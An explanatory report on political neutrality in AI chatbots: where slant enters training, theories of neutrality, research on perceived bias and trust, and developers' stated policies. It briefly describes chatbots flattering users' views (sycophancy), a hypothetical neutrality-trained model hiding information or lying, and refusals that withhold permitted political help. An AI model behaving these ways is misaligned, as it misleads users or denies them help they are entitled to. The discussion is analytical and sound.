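# Political neutrality in AI chatbots: how developers' choices shape users' perceptions and trust

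## What political balance in a chatbot means and how it could affect trust

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok answer questions about politics, so their developers must decide how the chatbots respond when the public disagrees about the answer. A chatbot can argue for one position, lay out both sides, decline to answer, or adjust its answer to the person asking. Users judge from these responses whether the chatbot leans toward a party or ideology, and that judgment may affect whether they believe it and keep using it.

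Political slant here means a systematic tilt of answers toward one party, group or ideology, so a single lopsided answer is weak evidence of it. Most of the research comes from the United States, where left and right correspond roughly to the Democratic and Republican parties, and the findings may not apply in countries with more parties or different political disputes.

### One question, four responses

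In *AI's Political Architecture*, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall uses whether the United States should abolish the death penalty as an example of a question with no right answer. He thinks that people might agree on the basic facts and still differ over which values matter most. Polling suggests that Americans dispute some of the facts too. *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (Oliphant and Cerda, 2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 3,554 adults by the US pollster Pew Research Center. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 84% favoured the death penalty, compared with 51% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. In the same survey, 55% of Republicans and 25% of Democrats said that the death penalty deters serious crime, and 77% of Republicans and 23% of Democrats said that Black and White people are equally likely to be sentenced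 to death for similar crimes.

Even public opinion on the death penalty is hard to report neutrally. Pew put overall support at 66%. Three months later, Jones (2026) reported in *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level* that the polling company Gallup had found 49% support, the first reading below half since 1971. Miller (2026), in *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution*, gives the share opposed as 45%. Much of the gap between the Pew and Gallup figures is probably due to differences in polling method. Gallup's trend is based on telephone interviews, and when Pew ran telephone and online surveys side by side in 2019 and 2020, support was 9 to 13 points lower by telephone. A chatbot could therefore cite a reputable poll to say either that most Americans favour the death penalty, which helps its supporters, or that support has fallen below half,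 which helps its opponents.

A one-sided answer presents arguments from only one political side, while a both-sides answer presents arguments from the left and the right. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) quotes an example of each from a study in which Americans rated chatbot answers for slant. An answer from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba supported abolishing the death penalty because doing so "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable", but left out victims' families and the possibility of deterrence. An answer from a Google model gave strong arguments for each position and concluded, "There is no widespread consensus on this issue".

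A refusal is shorter. The chatbot says it does not discuss the death penalty and may suggest another source. In softer versions, the chatbot withholds an opinion but still supplies facts.

The remaining possibility is an answer fitted to the user. Suppose a chatbot has stored from earlier conversations that one user volunteers with a victims' group and another campaigns for the wrongly convicted. It gives the first user the case for keeping the death penalty and the second the case for ending it. This is personalisation, which means adapting answers through settings, stored memory or inferred traits. A model without such a feature may do much the same because it tends to agree with or flatter the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy.

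These labels describe single answers, but judging whether a chatbot is even-handed takes at least two requests, because even-handedness means giving requests from opposing political sides equal depth, engagement and quality. If one user wants a speech against the death penalty and another wants one in favor, an even-handed chatbot writes two one-sided speeches of equal quality. A chatbot that refuses both requests is also even-handed, though less useful. A chatbot that writes the first speech but answers the second request with a lecture is not even-handed.

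### How a model comes to answer as it does

A language model is a program that predicts what text comes next. Developers build one in stages, and political slant can enter at each stage.

In pre-training, the developer trains the model to predict an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues a passage in whatever manner the passage suggests. If one side wrote more of the training text, or wrote more skilfully, the model may learn that side's framing as the ordinary way to discuss a subject.

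Later training teaches the base model to answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on sample conversations, which can reflect the views of the person or model that wrote them. In preference tuning, they train it on comparisons between answers, making it more likely to produce the kind that raters prefer. The raters may be people or other models. Their instructions affect what the model learns, and their politics may too. If they favour answers that they happen to agree with, the model learns to produce more of those. If they favour agreeable answers in general, that would push the model toward sycophancy.

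Some developers write down the behaviour they want and train their models toward it. Anthropic, for example, says that its document *Claude's constitution* plays a crucial role in training. In an account of its election safeguards, the company describes "character training", in which it rewards the model for responses that reflect chosen values and traits. One stated aim is to treat political viewpoints equally.

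The last input is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer gives the model before a conversation begins. The developer can rewrite it without retraining the model. Simon Willison quotes part of the system prompt for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, on his weblog. The passage instructs the model to treat a dispute over export controls like any other current political topic, with a fair and accurate account and no personal opinions. Anthropic includes instructions on political neutrality in every conversation on its Claude.ai site. A researcher who accesses the same model another way may therefore be testing it without those instructions, and may get different answers from those that ordinary users see.

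Researchers disagree about which training stage contributes most. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the publicly released training text of three models. Most documents had no evident political leaning. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.7 to 6.3. The factor was highest in the sample conversations used for fine-tuning. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the text closely matched those the models took, and in most cases the match was already present in the base model. This is a correlation, and showing that the text caused the positions would require training the same model on different mixtures of text.

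Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, trace the lean to training after the base model is built. They gave seven small models, each in a base version and a finished version, accounts of invented disputes between two countries and made them choose which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. After later training, six of the seven families had shifted in the direction associated with the developer's home country or region. However, the two papers measure different things, since sympathy for China over Japan is not the same as a view on welfare spending. Bladon and Bent also accept that a base model could hold leanings that multiple-choice questions don't reveal. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), which covers bias in general rather than politics in particular, is consistent with both pre-training and later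 training contributing. Its overall measure of bias was 17.8% after pre-training and rose at every later stage, to 51.5%.

The mixed account seems most likely for politics too. If so, a developer cannot attribute slant entirely to the internet, because the developer selected the text, set the preferences and wrote the instructions. Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports a similar point from Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan, who wants companies to be clearer about the values their decisions build into chatbots.

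### Slant on a test, slant to a reader, and trust

Measured slant and perceived slant are two kinds of evidence that are easy to confuse. Measured slant is the score a researcher or a model assigns using a test with fixed rules. The scorer is often an LLM grader, a language model that scores another model's answers. Perceived slant is the judgement of people who read the answers or use the system. Neither can establish a true value for slant. Hall argues that no ground truth exists on contested political questions, and that one can only compare answers with each other.

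An answer can be balanced by some measure and still seem biased to users, or seem balanced to them when it isn't. For example, a chatbot's answer presenting both sides of the death penalty debate might include a paragraph on race that gives evidence that courts treat Black defendants more harshly, followed by objections to that evidence. A test that counts arguments on each side would rate the paragraph as balanced. A Republican who believes that sentencing is equal may still see it as a left-wing claim presented as information, while a Democrat who regards the disparity as established may complain that the chatbot treats it as an open question. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) described this pattern in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, in which opposing partisans watched the same television news broadcasts and each group thought them biased against its own side.

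An answer about the death penalty could give each side equal space but base the case for abolition on wrongful convictions and unequal sentencing, and the case for keeping the death penalty on a wish for revenge. A reader who has never met the better arguments for keeping it may find this answer fair, and the answer would also pass a test that compares only length.

Answers fitted to each user's views cause a different problem. The two campaigners in the earlier example each get an answer they like, so neither is likely to notice a slant. A researcher who averages the slant scores of the two answers gets a figure near zero, even though each campaigner has heard only one side.

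Balance is also different from accuracy. Harrison reports that Hall cautioned that users may think a statement is neutral when it is factually wrong, and that correct statements may not seem neutral to them. For example, if the evidence on racial disparity were overwhelming, the balanced paragraph above would be misleading.

Epistemic trust is a willingness to accept what a source says as a reason for belief. A user shows it when they read in a chatbot's answer that researchers disagree about deterrence and come to believe it on that basis. Using the same chatbot to polish a letter to a newspaper doesn't require this kind of trust.

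Trust is warranted when the source's actual reliability and fairness justify it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines warranted trust more exactly, as trust that the system's trustworthiness causes. The test is whether the trust would change if the system were made less trustworthy. In the paper's example, a user trusts a model because it has a well-made interface. That trust is unwarranted, even if the model happens to be good, because it would survive if the predictions got worse and the interface stayed the same. Similarly, a person who trusts a fair chatbot for its polished design happens to be right, but would have trusted a slanted one as readily. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) draws the same distinction, allowing that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

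Jacovi and colleagues also hold that trusting a system means trusting it to do something in particular, which they call a contract. On political questions, a user may trust a chatbot to get execution figures right but not to represent the other side's case, or may simply expect it to take their side. A survey question about whether people "trust" a chatbot doesn't specify which of these is meant. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) adds that a system must be accurate and also make clear where it stops being reliable. The paper is about professional uses, but this requirement seems to apply here as well.

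More trust in a chatbot is not always better, because a user who distrusts a slanted chatbot for its slant has judged it correctly.

### From design choice to trust

The case for caring how a chatbot handles politics depends on a chain of effects:

design choice → answer → perceived slant → epistemic trust → use and change of belief

When a developer changes a chatbot's training or system prompt, its answers change. Readers notice, judge the system more or less slanted, and trust it accordingly. Their trust then affects how they use the chatbot and how much it changes their minds. Any of these steps can fail. An instruction to be neutral may barely alter the answers, or may alter them in ways that readers miss. Readers may also see a slant and not mind it. Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2018), in *When do we care about political neutrality?*, suggest that this may happen because people judging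 a biased act weigh its effect on their own side as well as the breach of neutrality.

Users' perceptions of a chatbot's politics also depend on things other than its answers. One is source cues, which are information about who is speaking, such as a brand, an owner or a claimed bias, rather than what is said. Elon Musk has promised to make Grok "politically neutral", and people with firm opinions of Musk may have one of Grok before they read any of its answers. Politicians supply cues too. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, had accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology, some months after a presidential order against federal purchases of ideologically driven AI. News coverage spreads such claims, and *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) notes that this creates a difficulty for experimenters, because right-wing participants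 may already have heard a good deal about "woke AI". Users' own views also affect their perceptions by setting the standard for what a fair answer would contain.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different links.

| Kind of evidence | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' documents and system prompts | What the developer intended | Whether the answers follow the intention |
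| Tests with fixed scoring rules | Design choice to answer, if they compare versions of a model | Whether readers notice the difference |
| Ratings by users | Answer to perceived slant | Whether perceived slant alters trust or use outside the study |
| Experiments that change the chatbot's behaviour | The effect of answers on perception, trust and belief | Which feature of the answer did the work, and how long the effect lasts |
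| Experiments that change what people hear about the chatbot | The effect of source cues on perception, trust and belief | The effect of the developer's design choices |
| Surveys | Whether perceived slant, trust and use go together | Which of them causes which |
| Records of real use | What people ask, and how they use the answers | What they think of the answers, unless someone also asks them |

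The effect of perceived slant on trust is the hardest link to isolate. Experimenters can randomly assign people to read a both-sides or one-sided answer, but they cannot randomly assign perceptions. The both-sides answer will often be longer and more cautious, and either property could raise trust even if the reader never thought about slant. Telling people that a chatbot is biased avoids that problem because the answers can stay the same, but the warning may also make the chatbot seem unreliable in general. In surveys, the order of events is uncertain because a person who already dislikes a technology company may distrust its chatbot first and call it slanted afterwards.

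## Theories of neutrality and of trust in a source

Researchers need to define neutrality before they can test whether a chatbot's neutrality affects trust. Political philosophers have long argued about the definition, mostly over whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Psychologists have separately studied why people believe some sources and suspect others of bias.

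### Neutrality of aim, of effect and of treatment

In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), the Princeton political theorist Alan Patten compares several things that a state might keep equal. Each has a counterpart for a chatbot developer.

A state breaks neutrality of aim when it adopts a policy to make one way of life more or less successful. A developer would meet the same standard by not trying to move users toward a party. Patten thinks tests of intention like this are too easy to pass. Lawmakers might establish an official church because they expect it to make the government more respected, without any view on whether its teachings are true. They would pass the test, although an official church is a standard example of a state taking sides. A developer that trained its model on whatever text was cheapest would also pass, even if most of that text leaned one way politically.

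A state violates neutrality of effect when a policy makes one way of life more successful than its rivals, relative to some baseline, and the state does nothing to offset the difference. Patten objects that almost no policy could meet this standard. Even basic liberties fail it, because unpopular ways of life do worse when people are free to leave them.

One version of neutrality of effect would require a chatbot to leave users' political opinions unchanged. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, considers how a developer might train for this. The developer could measure how conversations change people's voting intentions and adjust the model until the change was zero. The resulting model would resist any change in users' opinions, including a justified one, and might hide information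 or lie to prevent it. Stray concludes that a shift toward one candidate after talking to a chatbot isn't by itself evidence of bias, because it matters how the chatbot persuaded people.

Patten himself proposes neutrality of treatment, which equalises what the state puts in. He compares it to a philanthropist giving two projects the same amount of money, knowing that one may achieve more with it. An even-handed chatbot is neutral in the same way. It can write equally good speeches for and against the death penalty, even though one may persuade more people than the other.

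A state can treat people equally by staying out of a matter, by providing something that nearly everyone values (such as a fire service), or by giving each group comparable help of its own. A chatbot can do something similar by refusing all requests for political speeches, by telling everyone where to vote, or by writing a good speech for whoever asks.

Patten derives neutrality from another value, a fair opportunity for people to pursue the lives they want. Neutrality can therefore give way to weightier concerns, and it doesn't protect views that would deny others the same opportunity. He also thinks governments are bound by this reason for neutrality in a way individuals aren't, so applying it to a private company would require further argument.

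### The argument that full neutrality is impossible

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that no AI system can fully achieve it, for both theoretical and engineering reasons.

One of Fisher and colleagues' theoretical arguments is that neutrality itself expresses values, such as tolerance and civility, which some political views reject. This is a problem only for someone who claims that neutrality has neutral foundations, which Patten does not. Fisher and colleagues also allow that neutrality of justification, which rules out appeals to the superiority of one idea of the good life, may be possible for people who accept that it rests on particular values.

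They also argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, since moderate views are a position too. The philosopher Noriaki Iwasa makes a related argument with arithmetic in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010). Suppose two people want some good in amounts of −4 and 6. A state can supply 1, which is equally far from both. If a third person wants 1, no amount is equally far from all three. The state could make the distances nearly equal by supplying 1,000, which is 1,004, 999 and 994 away from what they want, but nobody wants that amount. A chatbot that refuses every political question is neutral in much the same way.

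Inaction can also favour a side. Iwasa repeats an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore, in which two children each ask their father for support in a dispute. If he stays out of it, the older and stronger child wins. A chatbot that won't discuss the death penalty in a state that has it may likewise favour the penalty's supporters, because opponents must persuade people in order to change the law.

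Fisher and colleagues add that nobody can verify neutrality, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden. This is a serious problem for neutrality of effect and of aim, but less so for neutrality of treatment, because a researcher can compare two answers directly.

The engineering argument is that training text and human raters have biases, and that a model's answers vary at random, so a model that is neutral on average may still give a biased answer. This is the weaker of the two arguments. Biased training shows that developers have not achieved neutrality, not that they can't, and random variation is not a systematic slant.

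Fisher and colleagues argue that neutrality is impossible but can be approximated, and they quote the philosopher Joseph Raz as writing that it "can be a matter of degree". However, according to Iwasa, Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a state can neither achieve nor even approximate neutrality between ideas of the good. Part of his argument is that whether an act is neutral depends on the baseline, and that there are always several baselines with no rational ground for choosing between them. Raz also thought that the father in the example would be neutral but unfair, so he did not treat neutrality as a form of fairness.

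If Raz was right about baselines, it makes little sense to ask how close a chatbot is to neutrality in general. One can still choose something to equalise and ask how well the chatbot equalises it. This seems the better way to read the eight techniques that Fisher and colleagues propose, which they sort into three levels: the single answer, the whole system, and the ecosystem of all AI systems in use.

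| Level | Technique | What it involves | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | Declining to answer | Clear and impartial if applied to all sides, but unhelpful, and can keep people from learning their rights |
| Answer | Avoidance | Giving related information without answering | More informative than refusal, but can confuse, and a bare fact such as current school spending can look like an endorsement |
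| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable viewpoints | Informative, but long, and someone must decide what is reasonable; weak views may look as credible as strong ones |
| Answer | Output transparency | Giving a biased answer with a label that discloses the bias | Lets users judge for themselves, but the answer can still influence them |
| System | Uniform neutrality | Responding in the same way whoever asks, and treating similar topics alike | Consistent, but ignores individual needs, and the shared answer may be slanted |
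| System | Reflective neutrality | Matching each user's own leaning | Gives users what they want, but may reinforce their biases |
| System | System transparency | Publishing the system's known biases and their likely sources | Helps users choose a system, but leaves the bias in place |
| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Having many systems with different leanings | Offers choice, but may confuse users, spread misinformation and exclude views that lack money |

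Fisher and colleagues rate each technique on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, and every technique fails on at least one. Uniform neutrality does best, failing only on user agency. That rating looks generous, because their formula for uniform neutrality requires only that the output stay about the same when information about the user changes. A chatbot that gave everyone the same one-sided case against the death penalty would satisfy it. Their formula for diversity has a similar gap, because it requires the outputs of different systems to vary by more than some threshold, which a varied set of left-wing systems could meet.

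Some of the techniques that Fisher and colleagues count as approximations of neutrality also conflict with each other. A developer can't, for example, give everyone the same answer and match each user's leaning. Fisher and colleagues suggest choosing between the answer-level techniques with a fixed decision tree or by collecting users' preferences. A decision tree can be inspected and works well for "Where can I vote?", but it works poorly for a question such as whether human activity causes climate change. Collecting preferences is more flexible but may favour the majority.

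### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposes judging neutrality by asking people on each side of a controversial topic whether an answer fairly includes their perspective. The neutral answer is the one that the same percentage of each side would approve, with that percentage as high as possible. He calls this maximum equal approval and describes it as a numerical version of Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy.

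Suppose that researchers show three answers about the death penalty to its opponents and supporters, with these invented results:

| Answer | Opponents who call it fair | Supporters who call it fair |
|---|---|---|
| A: mostly the case for abolition | 80% | 40% |
| B: the best arguments on each side | 60% | 60% |
| C: a refusal | 30% | 30% |

Average approval can't distinguish A from B, since both come to 60%, and equality can't distinguish B from C. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a formal definition that makes both distinctions. It first removes any answer for which an alternative would raise approval on one side without lowering it on the other. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. C is removed because B has higher approval in both groups. A and B remain because moving from A to B raises approval by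 20 points among supporters but lowers it by 20 among opponents.

The neutral answer is then the remaining one with the least imbalance. One measure of imbalance is |*s*₁ − *s*₂|, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sides' approval. This is 40 points for A and zero for B, so B is the neutral answer.

The order of the steps matters. If B didn't exist, A would beat C, even though C is perfectly equal, because both groups prefer A. An answer therefore can't qualify just by making everyone equally unhappy. Among the answers that remain, however, the most equal one wins. An answer with 60% approval on each side would beat one with 85% and 59%, even though its approval is 25 points lower on one side and only one point higher on the other. Stray and colleagues allow for other kinds of balance, such as approval in proportion to the size of each side.

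Maximum equal approval equalises how people receive an answer, which can differ from treating both sides equally. If supporters of the death penalty distrusted AI more than opponents did, an answer with an equally strong paragraph for each side might get 50% approval from supporters and 65% from opponents. To equalise approval, the developer might have to tilt the answer toward the supporters' view. The neutral answer also depends on whom the researchers survey, so an answer that counts as neutral in the United States may not count as neutral elsewhere.

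Stray and colleagues tested the idea with 7,434 Americans on 20 issues, using questions adapted from Reddit posts. Each person rated answers on four issues without knowing which model had written them. The balanced answer gave each side one short paragraph and ended by acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. Its average approval, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.68 on the conservative side and 0.69 on the liberal side, so unequal distrust of AI made little difference on average. It came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues. However, the researchers compared only eight kinds of response, so a better one may exist.

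### When one side is wrong about a fact

Stray and colleagues acknowledge that approval is not the same as truth. In a hypothetical state, official records show that murders fell in the five years after it abolished the death penalty, but most supporters of the death penalty believe that murders rose. Answer D reports the fall, and 85% of opponents and 35% of supporters approve. Answer E falsely calls the figures disputed, and 55% of each group approves. If these are the only candidates, E is the answer of maximum equal approval.

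Stray and colleagues expect their definition to push models toward accuracy, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side. Opponents do object in this example, and their approval falls from 85% to 55%. But their objection isn't enough to push the model toward accuracy, because supporters' approval rises from 35% to 55%, which makes the two sides equal.

Adding a third answer can change the result. Answer F reports the fall, explains that abolition may not have caused it, and gives the argument that murderers deserve death whatever the effect on crime. If 70% of opponents and 60% of supporters approve of F, E drops out because both groups prefer F, and F wins because it is more balanced than D. So the definition favours accuracy when there is an accurate answer that both sides prefer to the evasion. It is unknown how often such an answer exists. Stray and colleagues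 studied questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and left questions of fact to future work. If both sides shared a false belief, neither would object to an answer that repeated it.

The obvious fix is to consider only accurate answers. A research proposal by Stray (2025), *Politically Neutral AI*, points this way by listing truthfulness and trust across political divisions as separate goals. Someone would then have to decide which facts are settled, and partisans could dispute that too. Stray and colleagues suspect that most factual disputes are about which sources to believe and how to interpret them. That may be true of disputes about deterrence, but it is less plausible for disputes about the number of murders.

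### How people judge a source

Definitions based on approval depend on how people form their judgements, and psychologists offer at least three accounts of this.

Research on source credibility, including 1953 work by Carl Hovland and colleagues, holds that beliefs about the speaker affect whether a message persuades. In one version of this theory, readers use credibility as a shortcut, so those who think a source is biased discount what it says without working through the arguments. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* applies this version to chatbots.

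Readers may also form a single overall impression of a source. Stray and colleagues note that in earlier studies of news, people's ratings of accuracy, fairness, completeness and honesty reflected one underlying factor. In their own study, ratings of an answer's fairness, bias and inclusion of the reader's view correlated strongly with approval. Separate survey questions about a chatbot's fairness and accuracy may therefore measure much the same impression.

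In the hostile media effect, each side thinks the same news is biased against it. Vallone and colleagues found this pattern when they showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in Beirut refugee camps. The students rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 as fair. Pro-Israeli students rated it 2.9 on average, and pro-Arab students rated it 6.7.

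Vallone and colleagues found evidence of two mechanisms. First, the groups seemed to see different programmes. Pro-Arab students thought 42% of references to Israel were favourable, while pro-Israeli students put the figure at 16%. Second, the groups applied different standards. Even after the researchers adjusted for what students thought the programmes contained, the two sides disagreed about whether that content was fair. Lee Ross, one of the researchers, explained the second mechanism to the Washington Post with the example of two people, one who thinks the world is black and one who thinks it is white. Both will think that anyone who tells them it is grey is biased.

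The students who considered themselves best informed saw the most bias, perhaps because they noticed more omissions. The study can't show whether the coverage was fair, and some of its partisans came from campus political groups. But Perloff, who reviewed the research about 30 years later, describes scores of experiments and surveys that extended the finding to other subjects. The effect seems to depend on strong feelings. When Vallone and colleagues tested for it after the 1980 presidential election, using articles about the election, they found no general tendency to see hostile bias, and few of the participants felt strongly about either candidate.

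Motivated reasoning is the tendency to handle evidence in a way that protects a conclusion one wants to reach. In a much-cited experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), advocates and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, which gave mixed results on deterrence. According to Vallone and colleagues' summary, each group accepted the evidence that supported its view and looked for faults in the rest, and the groups ended up further apart. This does not prove that motivated reasoning caused the result, because someone who already has good reason to think that the death penalty deters murder may reasonably be more suspicious of a study that finds otherwise.

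This experiment seems to conflict with the hostile media effect, since partisans saw mixed evidence as supporting them but mixed news as hostile. Vallone and colleagues reconcile the two findings. People who have spent years interpreting evidence in their own side's favour come to believe that the evidence as a whole supports them, so a report that treats the sides as equal looks biased. Wishes alone don't explain this well, because each group of students expected the news to turn neutral viewers against its side, an outcome they were unlikely to want.

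A chatbot's answer is both a set of arguments and a report by a third party. An answer that presents both sides could therefore leave a user more convinced of their own view and less trusting of the chatbot.

### Where the accounts make different predictions

Three theories predict different reactions from a committed supporter of the death penalty who reads a both-sides answer. If source credibility is the main influence, the answer should satisfy them, provided they take its balance as a sign of honesty and competence. On the hostile media account, they will think it leans toward abolition, while a committed opponent will think it leans the other way. Motivated reasoning predicts that they will accept the half they agree with and argue with the other half. They may like the answer less than a one-sided one in their favour, but they won't necessarily think it biased.

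The results from Stray and colleagues fit the hopeful prediction fairly well for people in general. Approval averaged about 0.75 for one-sided answers that agreed with the reader, almost 0.7 for balanced answers, and below 0.5 for one-sided answers that disagreed, so balanced answers lost little approval compared with those that took the reader's side. Agreement that an answer was fair was at most 2% lower for the balanced answer than for a one-sided answer on the reader's own side.

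Strong partisans may react differently. The study grouped people by their position on each issue, not by how strongly they held it. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative one, and the researchers attribute such large drops to disapproval of including the other side at all. After reading a balanced answer on school vouchers, one participant complained that the issue did not have two sides. A better test would measure strength of feeling beforehand and ask participants which side each answer favoured. If committed people on both sides said the balanced answer favoured their opponents, that would support the hostile media account. If they disliked the answer but agreed that it was balanced, motivated reasoning would explain the result better.

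The accounts also differ on the effect of disclosing a bias, as in Fisher and colleagues' output transparency. If people use credibility as a shortcut, a label that admits a slant should reduce trust. But the Washington Post reported that openly biased news sources usually draw fewer charges of bias than balanced ones, because partisans tolerate propaganda more easily than a report that explores both sides. A labelled one-sided answer might therefore draw fewer complaints than an unlabelled answer that gives both sides, even if users believed it less.

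Warnings about a chatbot's bias offer another way to test whether people react to bias because it makes a source less credible or because they are loyal to their party. People who discount a biased source should put less effort into the conversation, while people defending their party should argue back, as participants did in an experiment that warned them of a bias against their own party. A warning that doesn't specify the direction of the bias should still reduce trust if credibility explains the reaction, but should matter much less if party loyalty does.

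## What developers say they aim for and how they train for it

Most large developers have published documents on how their chatbots should handle politics. These documents are evidence of what each company wants from its model, and they show which idea of neutrality it has chosen. Both OpenAI and Anthropic admit that their models don't always behave as intended.

### OpenAI's default of objectivity

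OpenAI publishes, and occasionally revises, a description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version, the *Model Spec* (2025), forbids the model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. Steering includes leaving out some viewpoints and refusing to engage with controversial topics.

The model should also be objective by default. On a factual question, it should give the best-supported answer. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. On fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, it should state clearly that they are wrong. The death penalty presumably belongs in the same category as euthanasia, but some opponents regard executions as a violation of human rights and would object to that classification.

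When an issue has several sides, OpenAI wants the model to give the strongest arguments for each, with attention in proportion to how widely people accept a position and how well the evidence supports it. The sides may therefore get unequal space. This approach leaves open what the model should do when acceptance and evidence conflict, for example if most voters favoured a policy that most economists thought harmful.

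Users can override OpenAI's default of objectivity, as can developers who build products on its model. OpenAI gives each rule in the Model Spec a level of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule. An explicit instruction from a user or developer can override a user-level rule, and even hints from context can override a guideline. Objectivity is a user-level rule, so if a user asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, the model should write one. If a user says that taxes are bad and asks the model to change their mind, it should try.

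An outside developer can go further and instruct the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. If a user then asks that developer's chatbot whether it believes in affirmative action, it should say "No" and give reasons. OpenAI concedes that the user may not know about the instruction and might trust a one-sided answer because they think the chatbot is objective. The company wants to keep outside customisation from biasing ChatGPT itself.

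OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five behaviors that the company counts as political bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other when the user hasn't asked for that, and refusing a political question without a valid reason. The first two concern how the model treats the user, so a test that only recorded the model's positions would miss them.

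OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values that now structure the document: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI gave much the same reason in 2025 for not steering users.

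OpenAI's rules on politics probably changed little when it rewrote its Model Spec. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them "philosophically and practically similar". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model can take a side when asked and should otherwise approach questions objectively. Taking a side on request would be a real change if it meant that the model gave its own verdict. Under the 2025 version, the model could reply that it had no opinion on affirmative action, and if a user insisted that it pick a side in a debate, one approved response was to flip an imaginary coin.

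Readers can easily read too much into small wording changes in such documents. In January 2025 OpenAI deleted the phrase "politically unbiased by default" from a policy proposal for the US government. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model*, a spokesperson said that the company was streamlining the text. That explanation looks credible because nine months later OpenAI began a post on political bias by stating that ChatGPT shouldn't be politically biased.

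### Anthropic's behaviours, traits and constitution

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists six ideal behaviours. Claude should:

- avoid unsolicited political opinions and lean toward balanced information
- stay accurate and comprehensive on any topic
- make the best case for most viewpoints if asked
- represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus
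- prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones
- engage respectfully with a range of views, without unsolicited judgement or persuasion

For the third behaviour, Anthropic uses a standard called the Ideological Turing Test. Claude passes if it can describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. An answer that reduced the case for the death penalty to a wish for revenge would fail, however much space it gave that case.

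Since early 2024 Anthropic has also trained its models on written character traits, phrased as if the model were describing itself. According to these traits, the model should answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal", withhold personal opinions on subjects such as abortion and gun control, and respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints. It should also present objective data without pushing people to challenge their perspectives, so a user with a false belief about murder rates should get the correct figures without a lecture.

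The traits and the ideal behaviours are not fully consistent. One trait commits the model not to produce rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as political propaganda. But Claude should also be able to make the best case for abolishing the death penalty, and a good speech for abolition tries to alter people's views. The word "unduly" leaves the model to judge how much persuasion is too much. Anthropic calls the process experimental and regularly revises the traits.

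Both lists predate the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. Anthropic treats this document as the final authority on its vision for Claude and aims to keep its other training and guidance consistent with it. The previous constitution listed standalone principles. The new one explains why Anthropic wants particular behaviour, because the company thinks models need to understand the reasons to judge well in new situations. In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be even-handed on politics, as it explains in its account of election safeguards.

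A model could follow both this principle and OpenAI's rule of proportionate attention, although they sound incompatible. It could give an unpopular position one sentence in an overview of a debate, and still defend that position at full length if a user asked for the best case for it.

### Google, xAI and Gab

Google's published overview of the Gemini app sets a default much like OpenAI's. On subjective topics, Gemini should present multiple perspectives unless the user asks for a particular point of view.

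xAI describes its aim for Grok as "truth-seeking", which concerns accuracy more than balance. If the evidence supports one party's claim about crime, a truth-seeking answer should support it too. The aim gives less guidance on whether the state should execute murderers, because people who agree on all the evidence can still disagree about that. xAI has published some of Grok's system prompts, and one from July 2025 fills part of this gap. It told the model to look for sources representing all parties on contested subjects and to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased. Republicans are much more likely than Democrats to distrust the news media, so one party would find the second instruction easier to accept than the other.

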